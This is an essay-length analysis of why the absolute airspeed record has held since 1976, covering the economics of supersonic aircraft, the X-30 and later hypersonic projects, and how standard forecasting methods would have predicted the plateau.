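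Guided missiles further reduced the need for speed. An air-to-air missile can reach about Mach 4, so the fighter that launches it does not need to fly that fast. In his 1961 message, Kennedy said that in the missile age crewed aircraft would still have to recognise targets, hit them very accurately and control the air over enemy territory. These jobs depend more on sensors, range and weapons than on top speed. Designers of the F-16 and F-35 left out the moving inlet parts that the SR-71 needed, which saved weight and money but reduced top speed somewhat.

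### Concorde and the American supersonic transport

The Boeing 2707, the planned American supersonic airliner, was to carry well over 200 passengers at Mach 2.7, about 2,870 km/h. Congress narrowly voted to stop funding it in March 1971. Like the B-70, the 2707 would have been too slow to raise the speed record.

Concorde shows more clearly what speed cost an airline. The fuel an airliner burns per kilometre is proportional to its weight, divided by its lift-to-drag ratio and by the efficiency of its engines. At Mach 2 Concorde had a lift-to-drag ratio of about 7, compared with about 17 for the early Boeing 747. Its engines were better at turning fuel into useful work, at about 40% compared with 32%. But it weighed 185 tonnes for 100 seats, or 1.85 tonnes a seat, twice as much as the 747. Together, these figures give

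(17/7) × (32/40) × 2 ≈ 3.9,

so Concorde used about four times as much fuel per seat. It also had only about a quarter as many seats over which to spread the cost of the crew and maintenance.

In January 1973, Pan Am and TWA, the two most important foreign customers, gave up their options to buy Concorde. Oil prices did not jump until that autumn, so they cannot explain the decision, although they made later sales even less likely. Only fourteen Concordes flew for airlines, seven each for British Airways and Air France. The British and French governments had paid to develop Concorde, and the two airlines bought the last unsold aircraft for token sums.

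On those terms British Airways made an operating profit for years. Some passengers would pay fares that covered the fuel and crew, but no airline would also fund the design of a new aircraft. An Air France Concorde crashed in July 2000, killing 113 people, and both airlines retired the aircraft in 2003. Ingenia's *What Price Speed*, a 2005 article by railway researchers at Imperial College London, suggests that this was probably the first time operators had withdrawn a major advance in transport on economic and environmental grounds.

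### The ban on supersonic flight over land

Any supersonic aircraft makes shock waves, which merge on their way down into two sudden jumps in pressure, one from the nose and one from the tail. People on the ground hear them as a sonic boom. The boom follows the aircraft as long as it flies faster than sound, so an airliner like Concorde would disturb a strip of land about 80 km wide along its whole route.

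In 1973 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) banned civil aircraft from flying faster than Mach 1 over the country. The FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) reports that researchers had failed to find a level of sonic boom that the public would accept. A 1978 rule also barred aircraft flying to or from the United States from letting their booms reach its coast.

The ban closed the American domestic market to supersonic airliners, but it could not have stopped a record attempt, because it did not cover military aircraft and the FAA could authorise civil test flights above Mach 1 in controlled areas. It could have affected the record only indirectly, if sales in a larger airliner market might have funded faster engines.

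President Trump ordered the FAA on 6 June 2025 to take steps to repeal the ban on supersonic flight over land within 180 days (DLA Piper, 2026). The deadline passed in December 2025 without a repeal. The FAA issued a proposal on 2 July 2026, while Congress was also considering a bill on the subject, according to Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. If adopted, the proposal would allow supersonic flight if the pressure jump at the ground stayed below 0.11 pounds per square foot (5.3 pascals). Concorde's boom was about 2 pounds per square foot, roughly eighteen times that limit.

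According to Holland & Knight (2026), the proposal relies partly on "Mach cutoff", which means flying so that the boom doesn't reach the ground. Sound travels faster in the warm air near the ground, which bends the shock waves upwards as they descend. If the aircraft flies more slowly than the speed of sound at ground level, the waves turn back up before they reach the ground. In still, standard air the limit is therefore 1,225 km/h, which is Mach 1.15 at high altitude. Airliners could save some time at that speed, but it is only about a third of the 1976 record. The proposal does little for an aircraft designed for Mach 3, which could comply at that speed only if its boom were extremely weak.

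### What speed costs

The aircraft designer Giuseppe Gabrielli and the aerodynamicist Theodore von Kármán had studied the price of speed long before Concorde. Gabrielli and von Kármán (1950), in *What Price Speed?*, compared ships, cars, airships, aeroplanes and even racehorses by a single measure,

ε = *P*/(*Wv*),

where *P* is the power of the engine, *W* the weight of the loaded vehicle and *v* its top speed. Power divided by speed is a force, so ε is the pull of the engine as a fraction of the vehicle's weight. It also measures the energy needed to move a tonne over a kilometre. The best airliners of 1950 had an ε of about 0.08, and lorries had about 0.04.

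For each kind of vehicle, ε rose steeply beyond a certain speed. When Gabrielli and von Kármán plotted the vehicles together, almost all of them lay above a straight line on which ε is proportional to speed. They print the constant as 0.00175 per mile per hour, but this must be ten times too high. It would give an airliner at 320 mph a minimum ε of 0.56, when the best airliners already had a value of 0.08. The corrected line is ε = 0.000175*v* in miles per hour, or about 0.00011*v* in kilometres per hour.

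Gabrielli and von Kármán suspected that materials set the limit. A larger vehicle has less drag for its weight, but its structure also comes closer to breaking under its own weight. Combining the two effects cancels out size and leaves the ratio of the speed *v* to √(σ/ρ), where σ is the strength of the material and ρ its density. This square root is 402 m/s for the aluminium alloy of the day and 523 m/s for a titanium alloy then in development. They therefore expected titanium to let vehicles go faster with the same drag for their weight, fifteen years before the titanium YF-12A set its record.

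The table applies their line to a journey of 6,000 km, roughly the distance from London to New York with some allowance for detours.

| Speed | Time | Time saved over the previous row | Lowest ε on the 1950 line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 km/h | 6 h 40 min | – | 0.10 |
| 2,150 km/h (Concorde) | 2 h 47 min | 3 h 53 min | 0.23 |
| 3,530 km/h (SR-71 record) | 1 h 42 min | 1 h 05 min | 0.38 |
| 5,000 km/h | 1 h 12 min | 30 min | 0.54 |

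Each step adds a similar amount of energy but saves much less time than the one before. Suppose the energy for each kilometre costs *av*, and the traveller's time costs *w*/*v*, where *a* depends on the price of fuel and *w* is the value of an hour. The total is lowest at

*v* = √(*w*/*a*).

A traveller has to value time four times as highly to want to go twice as fast. Someone whose ideal speed is 900 km/h would have to value time about fifteen times as highly for that ideal to reach 3,530 km/h. This calculation leaves out the cost of the aircraft, and real drag does not rise in a straight line with speed, but it explains why demand for speed weakens even without a sudden rise in cost.

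Gabrielli and von Kármán had no published data on aircraft that were supersonic in level flight, so later aircraft provide a test of their line. For jets, they calculated ε by dividing take-off thrust by weight. The B-70's six engines were to give 30,000 lb each for an aircraft of 550,000 lb, an ε of 0.33, compared with 0.35 on the line at its speed. The SR-71 had an ε of about 0.4 at its maximum weight, compared with 0.38 on the line. Neither Mach 3 aircraft needed much more thrust for its weight than the line indicates.

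Concorde needed about twice as much energy per tonne as the Boeing 747, which is roughly what the 1950 line predicts for an aircraft twice as fast. Ingenia places Concorde well above the line and the 747 below it, which suggests that supersonic flight was exceptionally wasteful, but their positions depend on which power is counted. Ingenia gives the 747's power at cruise, which yields an ε of about 0.07. By the same measure, Concorde's ε was about 0.14, below the 0.23 on the line. By take-off thrust, both aircraft are above the line.

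As its inventors acknowledged, the measure also has the weakness of counting the vehicle's weight instead of its useful load. They cite H. S. Tsien's design for a rocket that would glide 3,000 miles (4,828 km) at an average of 4,500 mph (7,242 km/h). Its ε was an excellent 0.2, but propellant made up 80% of its take-off weight.

### Did money or physics stop the record?

Speed may have plateaued because governments and airlines ran out of money, or because physics made each extra kilometre per hour too expensive to be worth buying. The two explanations lead to different predictions. If money was the problem, buyers should have accepted fast aircraft when somebody else offered to pay, and should have cut back on expensive slow aircraft too. If physics was the problem, costs should have climbed much faster than speed, and buyers should have refused fast aircraft even when no slower or uncrewed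 alternative could do the job.

A shortage of money does not explain the American military record well. Congress offered money for the B-70 and later for the SR-71, and both times the government left part of it unspent. The Air Force also bought the B-1B, which cost more than the B-70's estimated price. Beatovich traces the B-70's cancellation to a budget that could not cover every weapon, which explains why Eisenhower had to choose among weapons but not why he chose missiles.

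An aircraft that can withstand the heat of Mach 3 is harder to build, and therefore more expensive. But the B-70's estimated price rose only about as fast as its speed, and the energy needed per tonne followed the same gradual trend as for slower vehicles. Costs may have climbed more steeply beyond Mach 3.5, where the SR-71's engine and airframe both reached their limits, but nobody built an aircraft that could show by how much.

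The best explanation for why the military stopped paying for speed is that speed had lost much of its value. Missiles could deliver warheads sooner than any bomber, and satellites could photograph a country without entering its airspace. Cost mattered more for airlines, because they had no such substitute for a fast aircraft. For 27 years, only Concorde carried passengers across the Atlantic in under four hours, yet it had no successor.

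Better evidence would come from cases in which no substitute existed. The cost estimates for ISINGLASS, with the CIA's reasons for each refusal, would show whether a Mach 4 or 5 aircraft was too expensive or merely unnecessary. For airliners, the evidence needed is how many Concordes airlines would have bought at various prices. This is known for only two prices, since airlines ordered nine at the official price and took five more for almost nothing.

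### What an economist could have known in 1965

Much of the argument was public by then. Kennedy had explained in 1961 why missiles made a Mach 3 bomber a poor purchase, and the 1950 study had appeared in an ordinary engineering journal. The FAA had tested sonic booms over Oklahoma City in 1964, and many residents had complained. Anyone could calculate that going from 900 to 2,150 km/h saves far more time than going from 2,150 to 3,530 km/h.

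In 1965, other facts were secret or still in the future. Newspapers had reported that spy satellites existed, but the government did not publish Corona's pictures until the 1990s, so an outsider could not judge how well satellites replaced aircraft. Concorde's sales, the 1973 ban, the rise in oil prices and the SR-71's funding problems all came later. The SR-71 had not yet entered service, and its budget was secret.

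An economist with only the public facts could have been fairly confident that nobody would build a large fleet of Mach 4 bombers or airliners. The speed record was harder to forecast, because breaking it takes a single aircraft. The United States had just paid for two B-70 prototypes that it did not intend to use as bombers, and it had built the X-15 purely for research. To predict the plateau, the economist would have had to conclude that no government would fund even one experimental aircraft that could take off by itself and fly faster than Mach 3.3.

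## 1986 to 2026: attempts to build a faster aircraft

In December 1985 the US government started a programme to build a crewed aircraft that would take off from a runway and fly at Mach 25. Congress had given it almost $1.7 billion by 1993, but nobody built the aircraft. Lockheed announced a Mach 6 successor to the SR-71 in 2013. The start-up Hermeus is developing a Mach 5 jet, and in May 2026 it announced a flight at Mach 1.21.

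These programmes can test the claim that only a lack of investment prevented a faster aircraft. If the claim is right, a programme with enough funding should have produced one, provided that its goal was not much harder than breaking the record.

### The National Aero-Space Plane

The programme grew out of a secret $5.5 million study by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, which concluded in 1985 that such an aircraft was feasible. The fullest account of what followed is *National Aerospace Plane* (1992), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress. The Pentagon and NASA planned a two-person experimental aircraft called the X-30. Ramjets and scramjets would take it to about Mach 16, and rockets would help it reach orbit without dropping any boosters or tanks. The X-30 could therefore have broken the absolute speed record on a test flight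 far short of orbit. *The National Aero-Space Plane*, a 1989 chapter by Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, adds that it would use an ordinary 10,000-foot (3 km) runway.

In July 1986 the two agencies expected to spend $3.1 billion and finish the flight tests in about seven years. They based that estimate on an aircraft weighing 50,000 lb (23 tonnes). By late 1991 officials thought an X-30 with enough fuel to reach orbit would weigh at least 550,000 lb (249 tonnes). In January 1992 the contractors' estimate of the total cost reached $17 billion, more than four times the original figure after adjusting for inflation.

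The schedule also slipped. GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* (1988) judged a flight test by the end of 1994 "probably feasible but ambitious". A year later officials hoped to reach orbit by October 1996. By January 1992 some of their plans ran until 2006, thirteen years past the end date expected less than six years earlier.

Weight caused much of the trouble. An aircraft that needs more fuel needs larger tanks, a heavier structure and more thrust, which in turn requires more fuel. Potential military users made the problem worse in 1988 and 1989 by asking for a larger payload and easier maintenance, requirements the government dropped in July 1989. In 1991 the contractors tried to stop the cycle by setting a fixed size and weight for the aircraft and reducing its fuel, but it could then no longer reach orbit.

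The aircraft was meant to reach Mach 25. Its engine had to work as a low-speed system up to Mach 3, a ramjet from Mach 3 to 6 and a scramjet above that. Small scramjets achieved 80 to 95% of their expected performance at Mach 8. The low-speed system produced 16% too little thrust in tests up to Mach 1.7 and 4% too little at Mach 2.7. In 1991 an analysis found that the ramjet could not take in enough fuel to push the aircraft past Mach 3, which would have left it slower than the SR-71. The contractors had been rivals until shortly before and had not shared the airflow and fuel figures each had worked out. They proposed a new design in April 1992.

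The contractors never built an X-30 or a full-size engine. They built a 900-gallon (3,400-litre) tank that held liquid hydrogen at −253 °C while heaters brought its surroundings to about 700 °C. NASA researchers also learned to make slush hydrogen, a mixture of frozen and liquid hydrogen that fits more fuel into a tank. Engine materials were further behind. By June 1992, engineers had tested most of them only in samples measuring 1 by 4 inches (2.5 by 10 cm) or less.

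Congress provided a total of $355 million for 1992 and 1993, although the programme's managers had planned on $607 million. It refused NASA's entire share for 1993. According to GAO, one reason for the cuts was that the Pentagon could not put figures on the costs and benefits of a working vehicle based on the X-30. Building the X-30 would have cost at least $1 billion a year, about four times the 1991 budget. In June 1993 GAO's *National Aero-Space Plane* suggested that Congress consider withholding money for further work until the programme's future was clearer. The government then ended the programme. SlashGear's *Rockwell X-30* dates the end of funding to 1994.

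### Was the X-30 short of money?

Officials blamed the budget for much of the delay. But the estimated cost had already risen to about $10 billion in 1991, before the deepest cuts, largely because the 1986 estimate assumed too light an aircraft. More funding would have paid for more tests, but it would not have reduced the aircraft's weight. GAO thought that competition for funds had encouraged unrealistic promises about time and cost.

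On the other hand, $1.7 billion was not much for such a project. The two B-70 prototypes had cost about $1.5 billion in the 1960s, or roughly $6 billion in 1990 prices, and they flew at only Mach 3. NASA's staff and facilities added about $450 million to the spending on the X-30, and the companies reported spending $736 million of their own, which brought the total to less than half the cost of the B-70s.

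The X-30 was also meant to reach orbit, which is much harder than breaking the speed record. Orbital speed is almost eight times the speed of Joersz and Morgan's 1976 flight, so each kilogram of the aircraft would have needed about 60 times as much kinetic energy. The programme's failure is therefore good evidence that $1.7 billion was too little to build a runway-to-orbit aircraft, but weak evidence about the cost of reaching Mach 4.

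NASA had similar trouble with two later rocket vehicles, the X-33 and X-34, which were meant to lead to cheaper space launches. Neither had a crew, so neither could have taken the record. The Los Angeles Times' *Glitches Slow Rocket Plane Development* reports that the government's estimated cost for the X-33 rose from $912 million to $1.23 billion. Engineers also cut its planned top speed from Mach 15 to Mach 13.8 because the vehicle was too heavy. *Statement of Allen Li before the House Subcommittee on Space and Aeronautics* says that NASA ended both programmes because technical problems had raised their costs.

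In such cases it is more useful to ask whether the sponsors knew what they had to buy than whether money or engineering was missing, because almost any technical problem can be described as a shortage of money for another attempt. In 1959 Lockheed could give the CIA a fairly definite design for the A-12, while the X-30's managers were still unsure of its weight six years after they had started.

### The gap between the turbojet and the ramjet

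An aircraft that takes off under its own power and flies at Mach 5 needs either separate engines for low and high speeds or a combined-cycle engine. In the most common design, a turbojet and a ramjet share an inlet. The turbojet provides the thrust for take-off and early acceleration. Doors in the inlet then send more and more air to the ramjet. Once the ramjet can propel the aircraft alone, the doors close off the turbojet to protect its blades from the hot air.

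The difficulty is that the turbojet may lose too much thrust before the aircraft is fast enough for the ramjet to work. Kloesel, Ratnayake and Clark's *A Technology Pathway for Airbreathing, Combined-Cycle, Horizontal Space Launch* puts the general limit of turbojets at about Mach 3, because the air reaching the compressor becomes too hot. Many fighter engines lose thrust at Mach 2.5 or earlier. FlightGlobal (2026) reports that current high-speed ramjets need about Mach 3.5 to produce thrust.

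Some ramjets can start below Mach 3.5, and the X-7's took over at Mach 2. A ramjet's starting speed depends partly on the top speed it is designed for. Faster air needs more squeezing, so the narrowest part of the inlet has to be smaller. In an inlet without losses, that part should have 1/25 of the area of the incoming airstream at Mach 5, but 1/2.6 at Mach 2.5. An inlet with a fixed shape for Mach 5 could therefore take in only about a tenth of that airstream at Mach 2.5, and the rest would spill around the inlet and cause drag. Real inlets lose pressure and cannot squeeze the air as hard, so the difference is smaller in practice, but still large.

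Moving parts can widen the passage at low speed, as the SR-71's spike did, but they add weight and have to withstand the heat. The nozzle, by contrast, must be large for high speeds, and at low speeds the exhaust does not fill it, which adds drag. The X-30's designers planned to fill that space by burning hydrogen under the tail, and officials estimated this would reduce take-off weight by up to 20%.

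One way to close the gap is to precool the air before it reaches the turbojet. At Mach 3.5 in the stratosphere, the inlet air heats up to about 476 °C. A precooler that brought it down to 215 °C would give the compressor the same temperature as at Mach 2.5. For every 100 kg of air a second, it would have to remove about 26 megawatts of heat. Absorbing all of this heat with boiling water would use about 9 kg of water a second, or more than half a tonne a minute. An aircraft could therefore carry enough water to cross the gap in a minute or two, but not to cruise there for long. Fuel can also absorb some of the heat before the engine burns it.

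Engineers can also try to make the ramjet start at a lower speed. GE Aerospace is working on rotating detonation combustion, in which a supersonic wave of burning fuel circles a ring-shaped chamber. The wave compresses the gas as it burns it, so the engine relies less on forward speed for compression. According to FlightGlobal, GE announced successful tests of two such engines in September 2025, one for aircraft and a smaller one for missiles.

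A third design puts small rockets inside the ramjet's duct. The rockets work at rest, and their exhaust draws air through the duct until the aircraft is fast enough for the ramjet to work. The American company Marquardt tested such engines on the ground in the 1960s, including one that could produce 60,000 lb (267 kN) of thrust at take-off. In 1999 NASA began work on a new version and hoped to fly it by 2005, but Kloesel and colleagues report that NASA never developed the engine. They consider turbine-based engines somewhat more mature because they count the SR-71's J58 as one that flew. But the J58 had no speed gap to cross, because its compressor and turbine kept working up to Mach 3.3.

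### Lockheed's SR-72

Lockheed planned to power the SR-72 with an ordinary fighter engine and a scramjet. Scientific American's *Lockheed envisions Mach 6 successor to SR-71 Blackbird* reported in 2013 that a demonstrator could be ready as early as 2018 and that the aircraft could be in service by 2030. The SR-72 would carry out reconnaissance and perhaps attack targets, and Lockheed's drawings showed it without a cockpit.

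A scramjet widens the gap between a fighter engine's top speed and the speed at which the second engine can take over. The X-51A's scramjet took over at Mach 4.8, about two Mach numbers above a fighter engine's limit. The SR-72's second engine would therefore have to start as a ramjet and change to a scramjet as the aircraft accelerated.

No public flight took place in 2018, and Lockheed has not announced one since. The company's forecast of "as early as 2018" gave only the earliest possible date, so the lack of a flight does not show that it was wrong. Lockheed may have flown a demonstrator in secret, as it did with the A-12, but a secret aircraft cannot hold an official record.

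### Hermeus and Quarterhorse

Hermeus builds a series of uncrewed test aircraft called Quarterhorse and tries to learn from each before it finishes the next. The Mk 1 first flew in May 2025 and stayed below the speed of sound. The Mk 2.1, which is about four times as heavy and roughly the size of an F-16 fighter, first flew less than a year later. It reached Mach 1.21 on its third flight, according to Hermeus (2026).

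At high altitude, Mach 1.21 is about 1,285 km/h, slightly slower than Horace Hanes flew in 1955. Hermeus called the Quarterhorse Mk 2.1 the fastest uncrewed aircraft flying today, but Stratolaunch's Talon-A is much faster. Unlike Talon-A, Quarterhorse can take off by itself.

Hermeus plans to reach Mach 2.5 with later Mk 2 aircraft and to pass Mach 5 with the Mk 3. It wants a reusable Mach 5 aircraft in service before 2030. The Mk 2 uses the Pratt & Whitney F100, the engine that took the F-15 fighter to about Mach 2.5, so even a fully successful Mk 2 would not show that the company could reach ramjet speeds. For the next step, Hermeus is developing Chimera, a combined-cycle engine with a precooler between the inlet and the turbine. The precooler is meant to keep the turbine working until the ramjet can start.

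In September 2026 Hermeus announced that Quarterhorse would also carry and release Ramjet-X, a single-use ramjet test vehicle. *Quarterhorse paired with Ramjet-X for high-Mach flight testing* (Szondy, 2026) describes it as part of a service for customers who want to test components at high speed. *Hermeus Unveils Air-Launched Ramjet Test Vehicle for High-Speed Experiments* (Newdick, 2026) adds that it could keep their hardware at those speeds for a sustained period.

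Ramjet-X avoids the gap much as the X-7 did in the 1950s, by relying on another aircraft for the first part of the flight. It may give Hermeus useful experience with ramjets and some income before Chimera is ready. It also suggests that customers will pay for high-speed tests, as Stratolaunch's already do, sooner than they will pay for a fast aircraft.

Hermeus is a better test of the investment claim than the X-30 was, because its goal is much closer to the record and it has built and flown aircraft within months of each other. It has private investors and works with the US military. But it has not yet tried the difficult part in flight, and its deadline is more than three years away.

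### NASA's SR-71

NASA may be able to reach record speed without a new design, by returning an SR-71 to flight. Aviation Week wrote in September 2026 that a project to do this had begun "last summer". Satellite images show that NASA's SR-71 no. 844 was gone from display by 17 May 2026, and D'Urso and Cenciotti report that NASA had moved it into a hangar for an inspection. "Last summer" therefore probably means the summer of 2025, unless the inspection came before the project.

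NASA's leaders have hinted at the project without confirming it. In September the agency's administrator, Jared Isaacman, showed a slide about new experimental aircraft that included a silhouette that looked like a Blackbird. Asked whether it was one, he replied, "You sure that's a Blackbird?", but he did say that NASA was returning to "flying high and fast". The agency told reporters it had nothing to add about no. 844. In October the deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, also hinted at an SR-71 revival, according to Aviation Week's *NASA Deputy Hints At Big Ambitions For Aeronautics Portfolio* (2026).

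*New X-Plane To Be Announced At Max Power Airshow* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that Isaacman avoided another question about the missing aircraft in early November. He said that NASA's next experimental aircraft was "not the one you're thinking about". Two days later, NASA presented the X-70 Fractal, a crewed aircraft for testing flight controls. It is designed to cruise at only Mach 0.75, according to Xinhua's *NASA unveils latest experimental aircraft X-70* (2026). NASA's *More Aeronautics News* lists many items from September to November 2026, but none about an SR-71.

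NASA has probably at least studied a return to flight, given the missing aircraft and the reports from people who know about the project. It has not published a budget, a date for a first flight or a planned speed, and has not announced a record attempt.

### Which projects could break the record

Since 1985, four American projects have aimed to produce an aircraft that takes off under its own power and flies faster than the SR-71: the X-30, Blackswift, the SR-72 and Quarterhorse. Blackswift was a DARPA and Air Force proposal of the 2000s for an aircraft with a combined-cycle engine. Only Quarterhorse has flown publicly, and none of the four is publicly known to have passed Mach 3.3.

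A score of zero out of four is a little harsh, because Hermeus still has time to meet its deadline. Each project also aimed for Mach 5 or more, although Mach 3.4 would be enough to break the record. Sponsors probably saw little point in a new aircraft only slightly faster than one the Air Force had already retired. As a result, engineers had to solve the problem of the gap before they could beat the record by even 1%.

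The table compares the current projects. It includes the X-59, a research aircraft that NASA built to make supersonic flight quieter. NASA (2026) reports that the X-59 reached its target of Mach 1.4 in June.

| Project | Crewed | Launch | Fastest public flight | Planned speed | Could it take the absolute record? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASA's SR-71 | yes | runway | Mach 3.3 (same type, 1976) | not announced | yes, narrowly |
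| Quarterhorse | no | runway | Mach 1.21 | above Mach 5 (Mk 3) | no, unless a later version carries a pilot |
| Ramjet-X | no | from Quarterhorse | – | not announced | no |
| SR-72 | no cockpit in the 2013 drawings | runway | none | Mach 6 | only with a pilot |
| Talon-A | no | carrier aircraft | above Mach 5 | above Mach 5 | no |
| X-59 | yes | runway | Mach 1.4 | Mach 1.4 | no, too slow |
| X-70 | yes | runway | none | Mach 0.75 | no, too slow |

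An uncrewed Quarterhorse at Mach 5 would be about 50% faster than the SR-71, but the FAI would list its speed in Class U (uncrewed aircraft), and the absolute record would stay at 3,529.56 km/h. The record could therefore remain unchanged even after aircraft pass the technical limit it seems to reflect.

NASA's SR-71 is the only current project that could take the record without a change of plan or a new engine. With its old engines, the aircraft could barely reach the required 3,565 km/h, and only in cold enough air. A successful attempt would beat a record that has stood for more than fifty years by about 1%, using an aircraft that Lockheed designed in the 1960s.

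## What standard forecasting methods would have predicted

At the end of 1966 the absolute speed record stood at 3,331 km/h, and it rose by only 198 km/h over the next sixty years. Most forecasters of the time expected far more. One can test whether a standard method would have done better by applying it to the records that existed at a given date and comparing the result with what happened. The methods tested below are fitting an S-curve to past records; Lindy's rule, which uses only the age of a trend; and reasoning from engineering and economics.

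### Fitting an S-curve

The logistic function, the usual formula for an S-curve, is

*y* = *K*/(1 + e^(−*r*(*t* − *t*₀))),

where *y* is the record in year *t*, *K* is the ceiling, *r* is the initial growth rate and *t*₀ is the year in which the record reaches half the ceiling. It has three unknowns, so three records are enough to fix it. If the records *y*₀, *y*₁ and *y*₂ are equally far apart in time, the ceiling is

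*K* = (2*y*₀*y*₁*y*₂ − *y*₁²(*y*₀ + *y*₂))/(*y*₀*y*₂ − *y*₁²).

This works because 1/*y* is the sum of 1/*K* and a term that shrinks by the same factor in each interval.

The records standing at the end of 1946, 1956 and 1966 were 991, 1,822 and 3,331 km/h. A logistic curve through these three points has a ceiling of about 124,000 km/h, more than four times orbital speed. If the YF-12A, which set the last of these records, had been 4% slower, at 3,200 km/h, the ceiling would have been about 16,000 km/h. If it had been 19 km/h faster, the formula would have given a negative ceiling, because percentage growth would not have been slowing.

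The record grew by a factor of 1.839 in the first decade and 1.828 in the second, and the estimated ceiling depends on that small difference. In a logistic curve, the yearly percentage growth is *r*(1 − *y*/*K*), where *y* is the record, *K* is the ceiling and *r* is the initial growth rate. When the record is at 3% of the ceiling, growth is only 3% below its initial rate. Nobody could detect such a small change in a record that rises in irregular jumps.

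The two curves have very different ceilings, but their forecasts for 1976 are fairly close, at 6,030 and 5,230 km/h. Both are far above the actual record of 3,530 km/h.

Ten years later the fit was much better. The records for 1956, 1966 and 1976 give a ceiling of about 3,545 km/h, and lowering the 1976 figure by 4% lowers the ceiling by only about 4%. The next official record has to be at least 3,565 km/h, so this curve implies that nobody will ever break the 1976 record. That prediction has held for fifty years, but the plateau had already begun by 1976.

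The same method gives a ceiling of about 795 km/h when applied to the records at the end of 1923, 1931 and 1939, which were 429, 656 and 755 km/h. In 1945 the jet-powered Gloster Meteor flew 23% faster than that ceiling. The forecast was good for piston-engined aircraft, however, whose record today is only 8% above it. Propeller aircraft set all three records, so the curve could not account for the jet engine. The ceiling calculated for 1976 has the same weakness and may apply only to turbojets like the J58.

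### Why early records do not reveal the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains why a plateau is hard to forecast from early data. Any S-curve combines a growth rate with a damping factor, which starts at 1 and falls to 0 at the ceiling. Early data contain plenty of information about the growth rate but hardly any about the damping.

In one of their examples, the damping factor stays at exactly 1 until the curve reaches half its ceiling. Until then, growth is purely exponential and curves with different ceilings are identical, so even unlimited perfect measurements from this phase could not distinguish them.

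At the 1946 record speed, air that came to rest against the aircraft warmed by 38 degrees, compared with 478 degrees at the 1976 record speed. Heat did not limit the aircraft of 1946, so their speeds gave no sign of the limit it would later impose. They also gave no sign that ballistic missiles would make fast bombers unnecessary.

Sandberg and colleagues found that forecasters who use S-curves often expect growth to slow soon after the forecast. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000, but production kept rising. A model published in July 2020 predicted a total of 14.12 million Covid-19 infections worldwide. By September 2021 there had been at least ten times as many.

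In *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, Debecker and Modis (1994) fitted about 35,000 logistic curves to simulated data with random errors. When the data covered at least half of the curve and each point was accurate to within 10%, the estimated ceiling was within 20% of the true one with 90% confidence. In *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, Modis (2007) reports 95% confidence for almost the same case.

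The range of possible ceilings narrows considerably as the data cover more of the curve. *Forecasting Energy Needs with Logistics* (2024) fits a curve to the total output of American crude oil from traditional extraction. Its data cover 85% of the curve, and the margin of error on the ceiling is only 2.8%. *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* (2021) finds an extremely wide range of possible ceilings when the data come from the early and middle parts of a curve. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, mentions the stricter view that no estimate made before the halfway point is trustworthy.

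If the true ceiling was 3,545 km/h, Peter Twiss passed the halfway point in March 1956. The rule of thumb from the simulations suggests that a forecaster could then have placed the ceiling between roughly 2,800 and 4,300 km/h. But the record had grown by 40% between 1936 and 1946 and by 84% between 1946 and 1956. Because percentage growth was rising, no logistic curve passes through the records for those three years.

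The simulations used only data from true logistic curves, so they don't cover the speed record, which combined several technologies. The rule of thumb doesn't apply to such a mixture. A forecaster also cannot tell whether the data cover half of the curve without already knowing the ceiling.

Modis warns that fitting programs tend to put the ceiling too low. He therefore makes several fits with different weights and keeps the highest ceiling that seems reasonable. Even so, ten years later, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low. In 1966 his correction would have made the forecast of the speed record worse, because the fitted ceiling was already far too high without it.

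### Irregular steps and the forecast of no change

Technology may not follow a smooth curve. In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (2012), Sood, James and colleagues tested this on 25 technologies, including lamps, computer memory and car batteries. They hid the last five years of data for each technology and compared how well several methods predicted them. Their model, Step And Wait, assumes that performance stays flat for an irregular period, jumps, and then stays flat again.

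When the models used only past performance, the median error was 5% for Step And Wait, 8% for the logistic curve and 12% for constant percentage growth. Assuming no change gave an error of 6%, which was better than either smooth curve.

This is good evidence against relying on smooth curves over short periods, but a five-year test cannot show whether a model would predict a fifty-year plateau. The model's average wait between improvements also varied greatly by technology, from just over a year for magnetic storage to almost twenty years for incandescent lamps.

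The table shows ten-year forecasts of the speed record from three simple methods. The logistic forecasts use the record when the forecast is made and the records ten and twenty years earlier. All speeds are in km/h.

| Forecast made at the end of | Target year | No change | Same percentage growth as in the previous decade | Logistic curve | Actual record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1956 | 1966 | 1,822 (−45%) | 3,350 (+1%) | no curve fits | 3,331 |
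| 1966 | 1976 | 3,331 (−6%) | 6,090 (+73%) | 6,030 (+71%) | 3,530 |
| 1976 | 1986 | 3,530 (0%) | 3,740 (+6%) | 3,544 (+0.4%) | 3,530 |

Assuming constant percentage growth gave an almost perfect forecast for 1966 but the worst forecast of any method for 1976. A forecaster who chose the method with the best recent results would therefore have used it for 1976.

The forecast of no change has been right for every ten-year period since 1976. But it would have missed the entire rise from 1946 to 1966, and it cannot predict when growth will start or stop.

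Treating the record as a series of jumps separated by waits would not have predicted the length of the plateau either. Pilots broke the record every few years between 1956 and 1965, but the next record came eleven years later, in 1976. A forecaster that year who expected the next wait to be no longer than the longest so far would have predicted a new record by about 1987.

### Lindy's rule

Lindy's rule does without a curve. If a process of unknown cause has lasted *T* years, the chance that it will end within the next *t* years is

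*t*/(*t* + *T*).

It therefore has an even chance of lasting as long again. In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander recommends the rule as a default for people who don't understand the process they are forecasting. He writes that a process will last about as long again on average, but this figure is the median. The mean is infinite because the chance of very long survival shrinks so slowly.

In 1965, the estimated chance that growth in the speed record would end by 1976 would have depended on when that growth began.

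| Start of the trend | Age in 1965 | Chance of an end by 1976 | Median date of the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1903, first powered flight | 62 years | 15% | 2027 |
| 1945, first jet record | 20 years | 35% | 1985 |
| 1956, start of the steep rise | 9 years | 55% | 1974 |

Starting in 1956 gives a very accurate date, but that start is easy to choose in hindsight. All three starting points are defensible, and the rule provides no basis for choosing among them.

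A fairer test fixes the start at 1903 and applies the rule every ten years from 1916 to 1966. The predicted chance that growth will end within ten years falls steadily, from 43% in 1916 to 14% in 1966. Growth ended in the last of these six periods, when the predicted chance was lowest.

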